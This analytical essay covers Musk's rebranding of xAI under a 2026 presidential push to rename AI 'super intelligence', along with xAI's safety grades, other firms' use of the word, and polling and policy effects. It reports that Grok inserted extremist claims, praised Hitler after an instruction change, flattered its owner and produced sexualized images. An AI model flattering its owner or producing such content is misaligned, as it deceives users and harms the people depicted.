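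Honesty is a good property for an AI to have, since people can't supervise a system that deceives them. Curiosity is less reassuring, because scientists are curious about mice and sometimes harm them in experiments. An AI could also have perfectly accurate beliefs and terrible goals, because knowing what is true doesn't determine what to aim for.

Musk's favorite comparison has the same problem. He told Isaacson that a far more intelligent AI might leave people alone, much as people generally don't interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. But chimpanzees are endangered because people cleared their forests for farms and timber and hunted them for meat, mostly without any wish to rule them.

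His third reason, that the outcome will probably be good, is irrelevant to whether he should take part. A good outcome is likely even with a one-in-six chance of disaster. His decision should depend on whether his participation makes disaster more or less probable. *The Economist*'s interviewer asked him whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up. He said he would, and that all anyone could do was lower the odds of a bad outcome, according to 赵 in *马斯克最新访谈*. But most of the people whom superintelligence might kill have not chosen to take the risk, as an astronaut does.

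In August Musk put the argument more bluntly to Cursor's employees, saying that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX had to build it before its competitors did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody can control AI, it makes no difference who builds it first.

That argument is too quick, because parents influence what kind of adults their children become even though they don't control them as adults. If a developer can settle an AI's values before it outgrows human control, it matters a great deal which developer builds superintelligence first. Musk seems to mean this when he talks about parents. His case then depends almost entirely on whether his company is unusually good at giving an AI sound values, and Grok's history is evidence about that.

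### The unit's safety record

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI released Grok 4 the next day without the safety report that leading companies usually publish with a new model (Fortune, 2025). Around the start of 2026, X users got Grok to produce sexualized pictures of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

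These incidents bear on Musk's claim to be a good parent, though a chatbot writing racist posts is far less serious than the loss of human control he has warned about. Every large developer has also had embarrassing failures. Still, a few lines of instructions were enough to make a supposedly truth-seeking model praise Hitler. Users also found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. A maximally truth-seeking model would not flatter its owner, yet in November 2025 Grok was ranking Musk above professional athletes for fitness.

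xAI's first safety framework, a draft dated February 20, 2025, applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover the version of Grok then in use. xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. The next version is dated August 20, three months late, and xAI released Grok 4 in the interim. It lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits xAI to very little (xAI, 2025).

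The law had more influence on later versions. In its framework of December 31, 2025, xAI (2025) says the framework complies with a California transparency act that took effect the next day. The act is the milder successor to SB 1047, so a version of the regulation Musk supported eventually applied to his own company. The framework of June 30, 2026, by xAI (2026), follows the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both frameworks improve on the draft, which covered no existing product, but a company trying only to stay within the rules would have made the same changes.

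**Outside grades.** The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In July 2025 xAI got a D, with a score of 1.23 on a scale where an A is 4.0, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It got another D that winter. By July 2026 its score had fallen to 0.65, an F, and it ranked seventh of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026):

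| Area | xAI | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | F | D+ | C | C+ |
| Risk assessment | D- | D+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | F | D- | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D | C- | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D+ | C | B |
| Information sharing | D | D+ | B- | B+ |

xAI's F for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping superhuman AI under control, is the least informative of these grades. Six of the nine companies got an F, and none did better than a D+. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, so it may be harsh in grading any company that is trying to build it. The F for current harms is more informative about xAI, since only the French company Mistral did as badly.

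Anthropic's overall score barely moved over the same year, from 2.64 to 2.66, so harsher marking doesn't explain xAI's decline. The American Bazaar notes that Musk supported the institute early on, which would also make it awkward for him to dismiss it as hostile.

The AI blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that xAI's safety team had left by February 2026. Musk replied that such teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". He may be right about some safety teams, but if safety is everyone's job, no one has the specific job of telling Musk that a model isn't ready. In court two months later, a lawyer asked him what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal term for the document that describes a model's risks and test results. xAI publishes such documents itself and calls them model cards, but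 Musk answered, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

Musk's best recent idea about safety is that rival companies should inspect each other's models for a week or two before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in July, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, that he wanted this to start "immediately". It could work, because competitors have the expertise and a motive to find faults. At the time, though, xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where six other companies already share information about threats. In September Musk signed the accord, which promises outside audits, and SpaceX described Grok 4.7 as safer than its predecessor. There has been little time to assess either the accord or the safety claim.

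### Belief, strategy or tone

Musk may have stopped believing that superintelligence is dangerous, changed what he does about the danger, or changed only how he talks about it.

There is little sign that Musk has stopped believing his warnings. On December 1, nearly two months after the rename, he said in a podcast for the American magazine *Tablet* that the chance of a superintelligence running out of control and wiping out all or nearly all of humanity was not zero. 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) made this its headline. "Not zero" could mean 20% or 0.1%, so his private estimate may well have fallen since 2024, but he is, if anything, surer than before that people will lose control.

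Musk has been less consistent about whether losing control would be so bad, which makes it hard to identify a settled belief. In 2014 he hoped humanity was not just a boot loader. The day after he announced the rename, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now thought being one could count as success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth. In the *Tablet* interview he again refused to reduce people to that role. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), his reason was that humans have proved reliable and digital superintelligence has not yet, so civilization needs humans as a backup. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) describes him as still on the human side.

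The change of strategy is much clearer, and most of it happened in 2023. Musk had paid for research, founded a nonprofit and asked governments to step in, but then he started a company to compete. In court he argued that the people building AGI should not need to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. That contradiction is more direct than any in the name SpaceXSI. His view of government has also shifted. In 2017 he wanted regulators to act early, but in July 2026 he wanted the state to intervene only when a company ignores a problem that its rivals have found.

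His tone changed later and more gradually. Under questioning in April he said it was "generally better to err on the side of optimism than pessimism", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Three months later he told *The Economist* that AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, but that he had decided to look on the bright side. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says this choice "conveniently serves his own interests". The new name fits this change, since it brands the company with a word he used to say with dread.

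At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested less charitably that Musk worries about safety most when someone else is in charge. The record partly supports this. In 2026, Musk was most pessimistic about AI in a lawsuit against a competitor and most optimistic while promoting his own products. But he supported SB 1047 when doing so was against his own interests, and he kept warning about AI after SpaceX had become one of the world's biggest spenders on it.

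Musk has even used the new term in a warning. On October 19, nine days after he showed off the unit's new account name, he wrote that many people might be "one-shotted" (gaming slang for beaten with a single blow) by "super persuasive super intelligences", and added, "I might be one of them" (EconoTimes, *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences*, 2026).

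## Which other companies and governments adopted the term

Of the six technology leaders who signed the accord, only Musk is known to have renamed a business since Trump's order. Jensen Huang of Nvidia changed his wording, and the others seem to have mostly kept saying "AI". Musk's competitors had the same reasons to adopt "super intelligence" if it was obviously a better name or obviously good marketing, and other companies that need Trump's favor should have adopted it too if Musk was deferring to him.

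### Companies that used the word first

Some of those competitors had used "superintelligence" for years before Trump did. OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that before anything else OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company". Musk posted a very similar line 16 months later, "SpaceX is a super intelligence company". But the word "research" makes clear that Altman meant OpenAI was still trying to build superintelligence.

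Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. They said that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only product, and that shorter-term products would not distract them. Investors and recruits could tell from the name what the company would refuse to do, such as sell a chatbot to cover its expenses.

Meta has used the term since June 2025, when it put its AI work under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Free Press Journal notes. Mark Zuckerberg was then trying to hire leading researchers from his rivals, and the ambitious name presumably helped. He had just agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to run the new lab. Zuckerberg later described his goal as "personal superintelligence", which would help individuals pursue their own aims.

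Microsoft announced its MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025, soon after a revised agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI on its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the team, wanted to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay under human control and work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. He was partly trying to distinguish Microsoft from companies he thought were racing toward AI with no limits.

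All of these companies used the term for something they hoped to build. Under the order's definition, the software that picks videos for Instagram would probably have qualified as super intelligence long before Meta had a lab for it. Wang has kept to the older meaning since the order. Giella quotes his recent warning that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

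Meta's example slightly weakens the charge that Musk deferred to Trump, because it shows that a company can want the term for commercial reasons without a president asking for it. But Musk had a year to learn from it and still chose "SpaceXAI" in July 2026.

Before the order, Huang came closest to its usage of the term. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he said that he needed a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelet. He argued that the car was already superintelligent within that narrow field, with a tenth of the human accident rate. *黄仁勋发声*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports the remark. On September 15, two weeks before Trump signed the order, *黄仁勋回应AI减速论* (2026), a Chinese technology article carried by Sina, reported his view that some fields had reached superintelligence.

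So Huang did not learn the term from Trump, though he does like grand terms. *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he wrote on X earlier that month that "AGI has arrived", in response to the news that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells the chips, so it benefits when the results sound impressive.

### What the accord's signatories did

| Company | Its leaders' vocabulary before the order | After September 29 |
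|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | "AI", including in the unit's name | Renamed the unit and its reporting segment |
| Nvidia | "AI", with some narrow systems called superintelligent | Huang spoke of "super intelligence factories" |
| Meta | "Superintelligence" for a future system | Wang kept the older meaning |
| OpenAI | "Superintelligence" for a future system | Altman still said "AI" in early October |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" for future systems | Had not relabeled its Claude models by early October |
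| Google | Mostly "AGI" for future systems | Had not relabeled its Gemini models by early October |

The early October entries are based on Lange, who wrote on October 6 that the leading labs had not relabeled their models as SI and that Altman was still saying "AI" in public. A week is little time for a large company to change its vocabulary, but neither OpenAI nor Gemini seems to have been renamed by early December, and a new name would have been hard to miss. Giella gives Wang's title at Meta as chief AI officer, even though the lab there has "Superintelligence" in its name.

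Microsoft is not in the table because it did not sign the accord. Basu still calls Musk's unit "xAI" in the list of signatories, almost three months after it became SpaceXAI, which suggests that the July rename had barely caught on.

Huang called data centers "superintelligence factories" at the White House on the day of the order, changing one term in "AI factories", the phrase he had used for years. The photograph published with Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'* (2026) shows Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and OpenAI's Greg Brockman listening as he speaks to reporters. Huang then posted on X that superintelligence was a big opportunity for discovery, productivity, security, health and prosperity. Nvidia had little to rename, because neither its company name nor the name of its largest business, Data Center, contains "AI".

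Pearl mentioned signs that Trump thought the executives had agreed to use his term, but Free Press Journal, drawing on another paper's reporting, found no explicit agreement among the companies. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a *Wired* article, the industry's leaders went along meekly, and their silence allowed Trump to claim their blessing.

The silence at the lunch is hard to interpret, though. An executive who disliked the term but feared Trump would have said nothing, and so would one who thought the matter unimportant and planned to ignore it. Their later actions are better evidence, and most of the executives did very little.

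Guy Zidkia, who founded and runs mylo AI, has spoken favorably of the term without renaming his own company. He told *Newsweek* that adopting it reflects the industry's move toward more versatile systems.

### Governments and newsrooms

On December 4 Trump said of the new name, "People are calling it that." Most federal officials now use it, because he ordered them to, but he has had much less success outside the executive branch.

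California refused to adopt the term. On September 30, the day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes this as "declaring the obvious" and quotes Newsom as saying, "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House."

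Newsom argued that a new name neither reduces the technology's risks nor improves its regulation, according to Carrasco (2026) in *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump*. He announced the order alongside a batch of new laws that regulate AI. One stops employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or fire someone, and another makes gene synthesis companies check who their customers are. IBTimes UK's *Newsom Fires Back at Trump's AI Rebrand* (2026) reported that he also called the rebrand "bullshit".

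Newsom is a Democrat and one of Trump's most prominent opponents, so his refusal is about as useful for judging the word's merits as a Trump ally's enthusiasm would be. According to the announcement, California will call the technology artificial intelligence "permanently", but Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and a later governor could withdraw the order. The order also doesn't bind companies, so SpaceXSI can keep its name in California.

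Other states could keep using the word in their own laws without an order, so it would mean little if none of them copied Newsom.

Trump's order called on Congress to write the new term into law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, predicted that Congress won't use it, and other members are also still using the old vocabulary. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, declared AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He used "AI" and "superintelligence" to mean different things, as researchers do. Under the order's definition, banning superintelligence would mean banning nearly all the software he only wanted to pause.

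Foreign governments also have to translate the term. In English, a space distinguishes Trump's "super intelligence" from the researchers' "superintelligence". Written Chinese puts no spaces between words, and 超级智能, the term used in the reports of Huang's remarks, can mean either. A government that adopted the American usage in Chinese would therefore use the same term for an ordinary chatbot and a machine that surpasses humanity. The European Union has a more practical reason to keep the term "AI", since its main law on the subject is the AI Act. The closest thing to a foreign endorsement is still Trump's own description of Xi as "all in to SI".

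Journalists have not generally adopted the term themselves. It is unclear whether any large newsroom has a written rule on it comparable to AP's guidance on the Gulf of Mexico. *Newsweek* writes "superintelligence", as one word, when it describes Trump's term, but uses "AI" for the technology in the same article. The best evidence about other outlets is that Trump was still complaining, two months after the order, that Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* never used his term. He may have exaggerated, but he had no reason to understate his own success, and Fox is one of the large broadcasters friendliest to him.

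However, a newsroom's choice of term is weak evidence of which term is more accurate. Editors want headlines that make sense immediately, and readers understand "AI" faster even if "SI" is the better description. Researchers have a similar problem on a larger scale, because nobody will retitle the existing papers that use "artificial intelligence." *Media Monitor* cites *Wired*'s count of roughly 7,420,000 Google Scholar results for the term.

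### What the comparison says about Musk

How executives talk is a fairer way to compare these firms than company names, because any executive could easily start saying "SI" tomorrow, while some firms would lose much more than others by changing their names. OpenAI would give up one of the best-known names in technology, while SpaceX gave up one that was three months old. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't have "AI" in their names, so their makers had no product names to change.

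On that measure, **accuracy** is a poor explanation. Altman's company had a stronger model than Musk's and had been writing about superintelligence for years, yet he kept saying "AI". The developers have a particular reason for caution because they already use "superintelligence" for a future system that might be dangerous. Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus for its planned share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu cites. A company that says this to investors will hesitate to tell customers that it already sells super intelligence. The developers' reluctance is therefore good evidence that the name is wrong in the researchers' sense, but weaker evidence about whether an ordinary person would find "super" a fair description of GPT-6 Astra.

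**Marketing** is a slightly stronger reason to adopt the term, because Meta chose it freely in 2025 and Huang was already using it to promote Nvidia's business. But Meta was using it to attract researchers to an ambitious project. It is much less clear that the term helps sell chatbots or business software, and no other signatory seems to have used it for a product since the order.

The evidence for **deference** is mixed. If executives adopted the term out of fear, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been among the first, because the Federal Trade Commission had just begun investigating both. Basu describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a "MAGA bogeyman", so he had more need than anyone else present to improve his relationship with Trump. Amodei signed the accord, but he told reporters that it was only "a start" and did not change Claude's label.

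The two men who adopted the term, Musk and Huang, were already on good terms with Trump. Musk's ties to him are described above. Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit when Trump phoned in and called predictions of an AI catastrophe a hoax, and he praised Trump's courage afterward. Nvidia also has a reason to please Trump, because it needs the U.S. government's permission to sell its advanced chips in China. In August 2025 it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from some of those sales in return for export licenses.

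The pattern is therefore better explained by friendship with Trump than by fear of him. His friends may still have been deferring to him, since people do favors for useful friends, but they may also just tend to agree with him. Huang thinks talk of an AI apocalypse is unscientific, so he has no reason to avoid using "superintelligence" as a compliment. Agreement is a weaker explanation for Musk, who took the word much further than Huang did even though he still says superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

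The same pattern also has a commercial explanation. Nvidia sells computing equipment, and in 2026 SpaceX's AI segment earned much of its revenue by renting it out. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, neither company depends mainly on persuading the public that its own model is safe, so a frightening word may do them less harm.

Six companies are too few to tell these explanations apart, particularly when only two of them adopted the term. If Altman had said "SI" a few times in October, the pattern would look different. The companies' choices also weren't independent, because a leader of each had attended the same lunch and each company could see what the others did next.

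Musk was also unusually free to accept a stranger's suggestion on the spot, because he controls SpaceX's votes. Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, but his lab already had "superintelligence" in its name. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google without controlling its votes, might have wanted to please Trump just as much but been unable to rename a division on a Sunday morning.

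## What the new word may do to public understanding and safety policy

Few companies copied Musk, so the public's understanding of "super intelligence" will depend mainly on how the federal government uses the term. Some critics fear that people will overrate today's products and that researchers will lose their word for the systems they worry about most, while others think the new label will change nothing.

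On November 13 a reported telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States. A reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, whether AI might be involved. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin said, and added that he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix (2026) thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking, in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

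### Who thinks the word matters

Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, expects that AI "by any other name will likely seem as scary", with people still objecting to data centers and worrying about their careers, and insiders still warning of catastrophe. Some AI company representatives told Lawler that they planned to say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the government. Others didn't expect the term to catch on outside those settings. TechRadar similarly complains that a change of terminology is not a strategy.

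Trump, by contrast, assumes that names affect attitudes, since he complains that "artificial" sounds fake. David Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, agrees that the language matters but argues that it already puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice". If Litt is right, "artificial" was the more useful word in the name, and Trump has dropped it.

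The security scholar Jason Blazakis argued in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that Trump's new term may reassure one audience and alarm another. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen associate superintelligence with abundance, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book about the danger, associate it with human extinction.

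The older meaning that Tech Times UK pointed to could cause confusion even if customers understand the new name. If a safety researcher testifies that superintelligence could escape human control, a listener who has learned the federal usage may think of a chatbot and conclude that the researcher is exaggerating.

Researchers can find another word, as they have before. "Artificial general intelligence" became popular partly because "artificial intelligence" had come to include programs that do one narrow job. But Jensen Huang has already declared that AGI has arrived, so that term is also becoming less useful as a warning. Researchers can use "smarter-than-human AI" in future papers, but their published work will keep the old wording.

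### What experiments on wording have found

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiments, which tested whether people judge a decision-making system differently when only its label changes. The participants were native English speakers, more than three-quarters of them from the United Kingdom.

In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program", with no description of the system, and rated the system on six properties. People thought AI was more complex than an "automated system", harder to control than a "computer program" and more humanlike than most of the alternatives. They also thought it was more capable than "machine learning", even though most modern AI is machine learning. The choice of term explained 18% of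 the variation in ratings of competence and 14% in ratings of controllability.

But the term made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. This result counts somewhat against the worry about buyers, because "super" suggests that a system is better than people. Langer and colleagues thought their question might have hidden an effect, because asking for a comparison with humans may have led participants to treat every term as simply "not a human".

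In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a human manager or a system assigned a maintenance job in a factory or evaluated a call-center employee. The system had one of six names. On average, participants thought the decision was fairer when the system was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". They also trusted the system more under those two names, and when it was called a "robot". The label had no effect on a longer, seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just.

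The best-rated term depended on the task. A system called a "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favorable ratings for evaluating an employee and the least favorable for assigning a job.

These results apply only loosely to "super intelligence". Unlike "super", none of the ten terms was open praise. The participants also knew almost nothing about the system except its name, whereas someone choosing between Grok and Claude can try both. And far fewer people had used a capable chatbot at the time of the experiments, which took place before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

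The safest conclusion is that a label can affect people who have little other information, but it is harder to predict whether it will raise or lower their trust. "Artificial intelligence" sounds grander than "algorithm", but people trusted it less, so an even grander name could backfire on Trump and Musk.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the term "super intelligence" itself, though it would be easy to run. Researchers could give two random groups the same description of Grok, call it AI for one group and SI for the other, and ask each group what it can do and whether they would let it handle their money.

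### What polls show

In a YouGov poll, 53% of respondents considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence", according to Lawler. Trump's first online polls, on September 19, had offered his followers on Truth Social and X only "superior", "extreme" and "supreme", and "superior" won on both networks.

YouGov ran its poll in the week of the order, when most people had known the new term for only a few days. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) reported a comparison of the two terms by the CNN analyst Harry Enten, in which "artificial intelligence" led in Google searches in all 50 states. Searches are a weak measure of resistance to the new term, since people type the words they already know, but they suggest that Trump hasn't changed many habits.

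Neither measure shows what people think "super intelligence" means. Someone can dislike the name and still get the impression that Grok is smarter than any human.

### One sentence with two meanings

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence shows how much can depend on how the word is defined. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on October 22, 2025, eleven months before Trump's order. Signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. More than 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

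The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do the work safely and controllably, and strong public support as well. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence for the institute as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. If a reader uses the order's definition instead, the same sentence bans far more:

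| Developing this system | Older meaning | The order's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A program that recommends films | Allowed | Prohibited |
| A tool that looks for tumors in X-rays | Allowed | Prohibited |
| A model like Grok 4.7 | Allowed | Prohibited |
| AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Under the older meaning, the proposed ban would stop companies from building something that doesn't exist yet, but under the order's meaning it would shut down most of the software industry's current AI work, including the medical tools that the organizers say they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, a description that would not fit if the order's meaning applied.

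A careful reader won't make this mistake, because the organizers defined "superintelligence" and wrote it as one word. Deliberate misreading is more likely. A lobbyist could tell voters that the signatories want to ban "super intelligence", which the government says is already helping doctors. A developer could say that it has sold super intelligence for years without a catastrophe, so there is little to fear from more of it.

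The older meaning is ambiguous too. Hardin's definition uses "most" cognitive tasks, while the text that introduces the statement uses "essentially all". A model that beat every human at 60% of tasks would count as superintelligence under the first definition but not the second. Trump didn't create this ambiguity, and it will matter more as models improve.

The change of meaning could also distort polls. The institute published a US survey with the statement, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. If pollsters repeat the question without a definition, some respondents may now think it is about chatbots, and the result could change even if their opinions have not. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a month after the order that over half of US voters opposed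 companies building superintelligent AI, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the voters took the term to mean.

Advocates can exaggerate these numbers even without Trump's influence. Only 5% in the institute's survey supported the current, unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because some of the 95% may have had no opinion, and others may want both regulation and a race.

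### Bills and official documents

Laws are less vulnerable to a change in everyday meaning, because their drafters usually define their terms. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" by what a system can do. Among other conditions, the system has to match or exceed people across most tasks, so an agency couldn't use the bill to regulate film recommendations. This definition is close to the older meaning, though Bostrom's requires a system to exceed people, not just match them.

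If Bernie Sanders turned his call for a ban on superintelligence into a bill, the bill would need its own definition of the term, especially if Congress had already written the order's definition into law. Otherwise, a court might have to decide whether the ban covered ordinary software such as spam filters.

The order's meaning of "super intelligence" has spread mostly through documents that don't need a vote. These include the Energy Department's research awards and, Giella reports, recent AI compliance guidance from the administration's Super Intelligence task force. It is unclear whether any signed federal contract uses that meaning yet. Contractors should be able to work with it if the contract specifies which systems are covered.

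The White House accord avoids the problem more simply, because the companies' promises concern "frontier" models. Nobody has to decide whether a film recommender needs an outside auditor. Other policymakers could also name the systems they mean.

The ambiguity is harder to fix in speeches. "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," Trump said while promoting a new government website, and Hendrix connects the new name to Trump's wish to dominate. Listeners can't tell which policy they are being asked to support. Trump may have meant leading the AI industry in general, which a country can do while restricting its most dangerous products. But if he meant superintelligence in the older sense, he was promoting the race that the 2025 signatories want to stop.

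### Whether a stronger word could help

Calling the technology "super" could also make people take its risks more seriously. "Artificial" may suggest a poor imitation, which few people would fear. Even Trump sounded slightly more cautious when he discussed the name on December 4. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

The experiments give this idea some indirect support, since people thought "artificial intelligence" was harder to control than a "computer program". A term that suggests more power might make them even warier.

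Americans were already worried about the technology under the name "artificial intelligence." Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day after the order, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% held that view. With concern already this high, a new word can't raise it much, though it might still sway officials who are less worried than voters.

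The new word could also have the opposite effect. Giella mentions that the White House has launched a "super intelligence" competition for children. A child who first hears the term as the name of a homework helper may later struggle to take warnings about superintelligence seriously. This seems at least as likely as the hoped-for benefit, because the administration is teaching the word alongside a promise of "limitless opportunities".

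### The order and one company's name

Trump's order has a wider reach than SpaceX's rename because it affects every federal agency, and journalists and contractors have to read what those agencies write. The rename affects one business unit, and many Grok users will never see the new name.

Business customers and investors are the most likely to see the new name. Business customers can test Grok and read its benchmark scores before signing a contract, so the name alone is unlikely to mislead careful customers. Small shareholders may be easier to mislead, because "Super Intelligence" revenue sounds like income from highly capable AI but includes advertising on X. SpaceX could prevent most of this confusion by stating on its website and in its filings that it uses the term to mean AI.

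Musk's own posts reach a huge audience and can do more to spread the term than the name of a business unit can. Mark Zuckerberg also used it on Meta's third-quarter earnings call, according to Hendrix, though it was not new to him. If Musk had kept the name SpaceXAI, federal websites and the children's competition would still use "SI".
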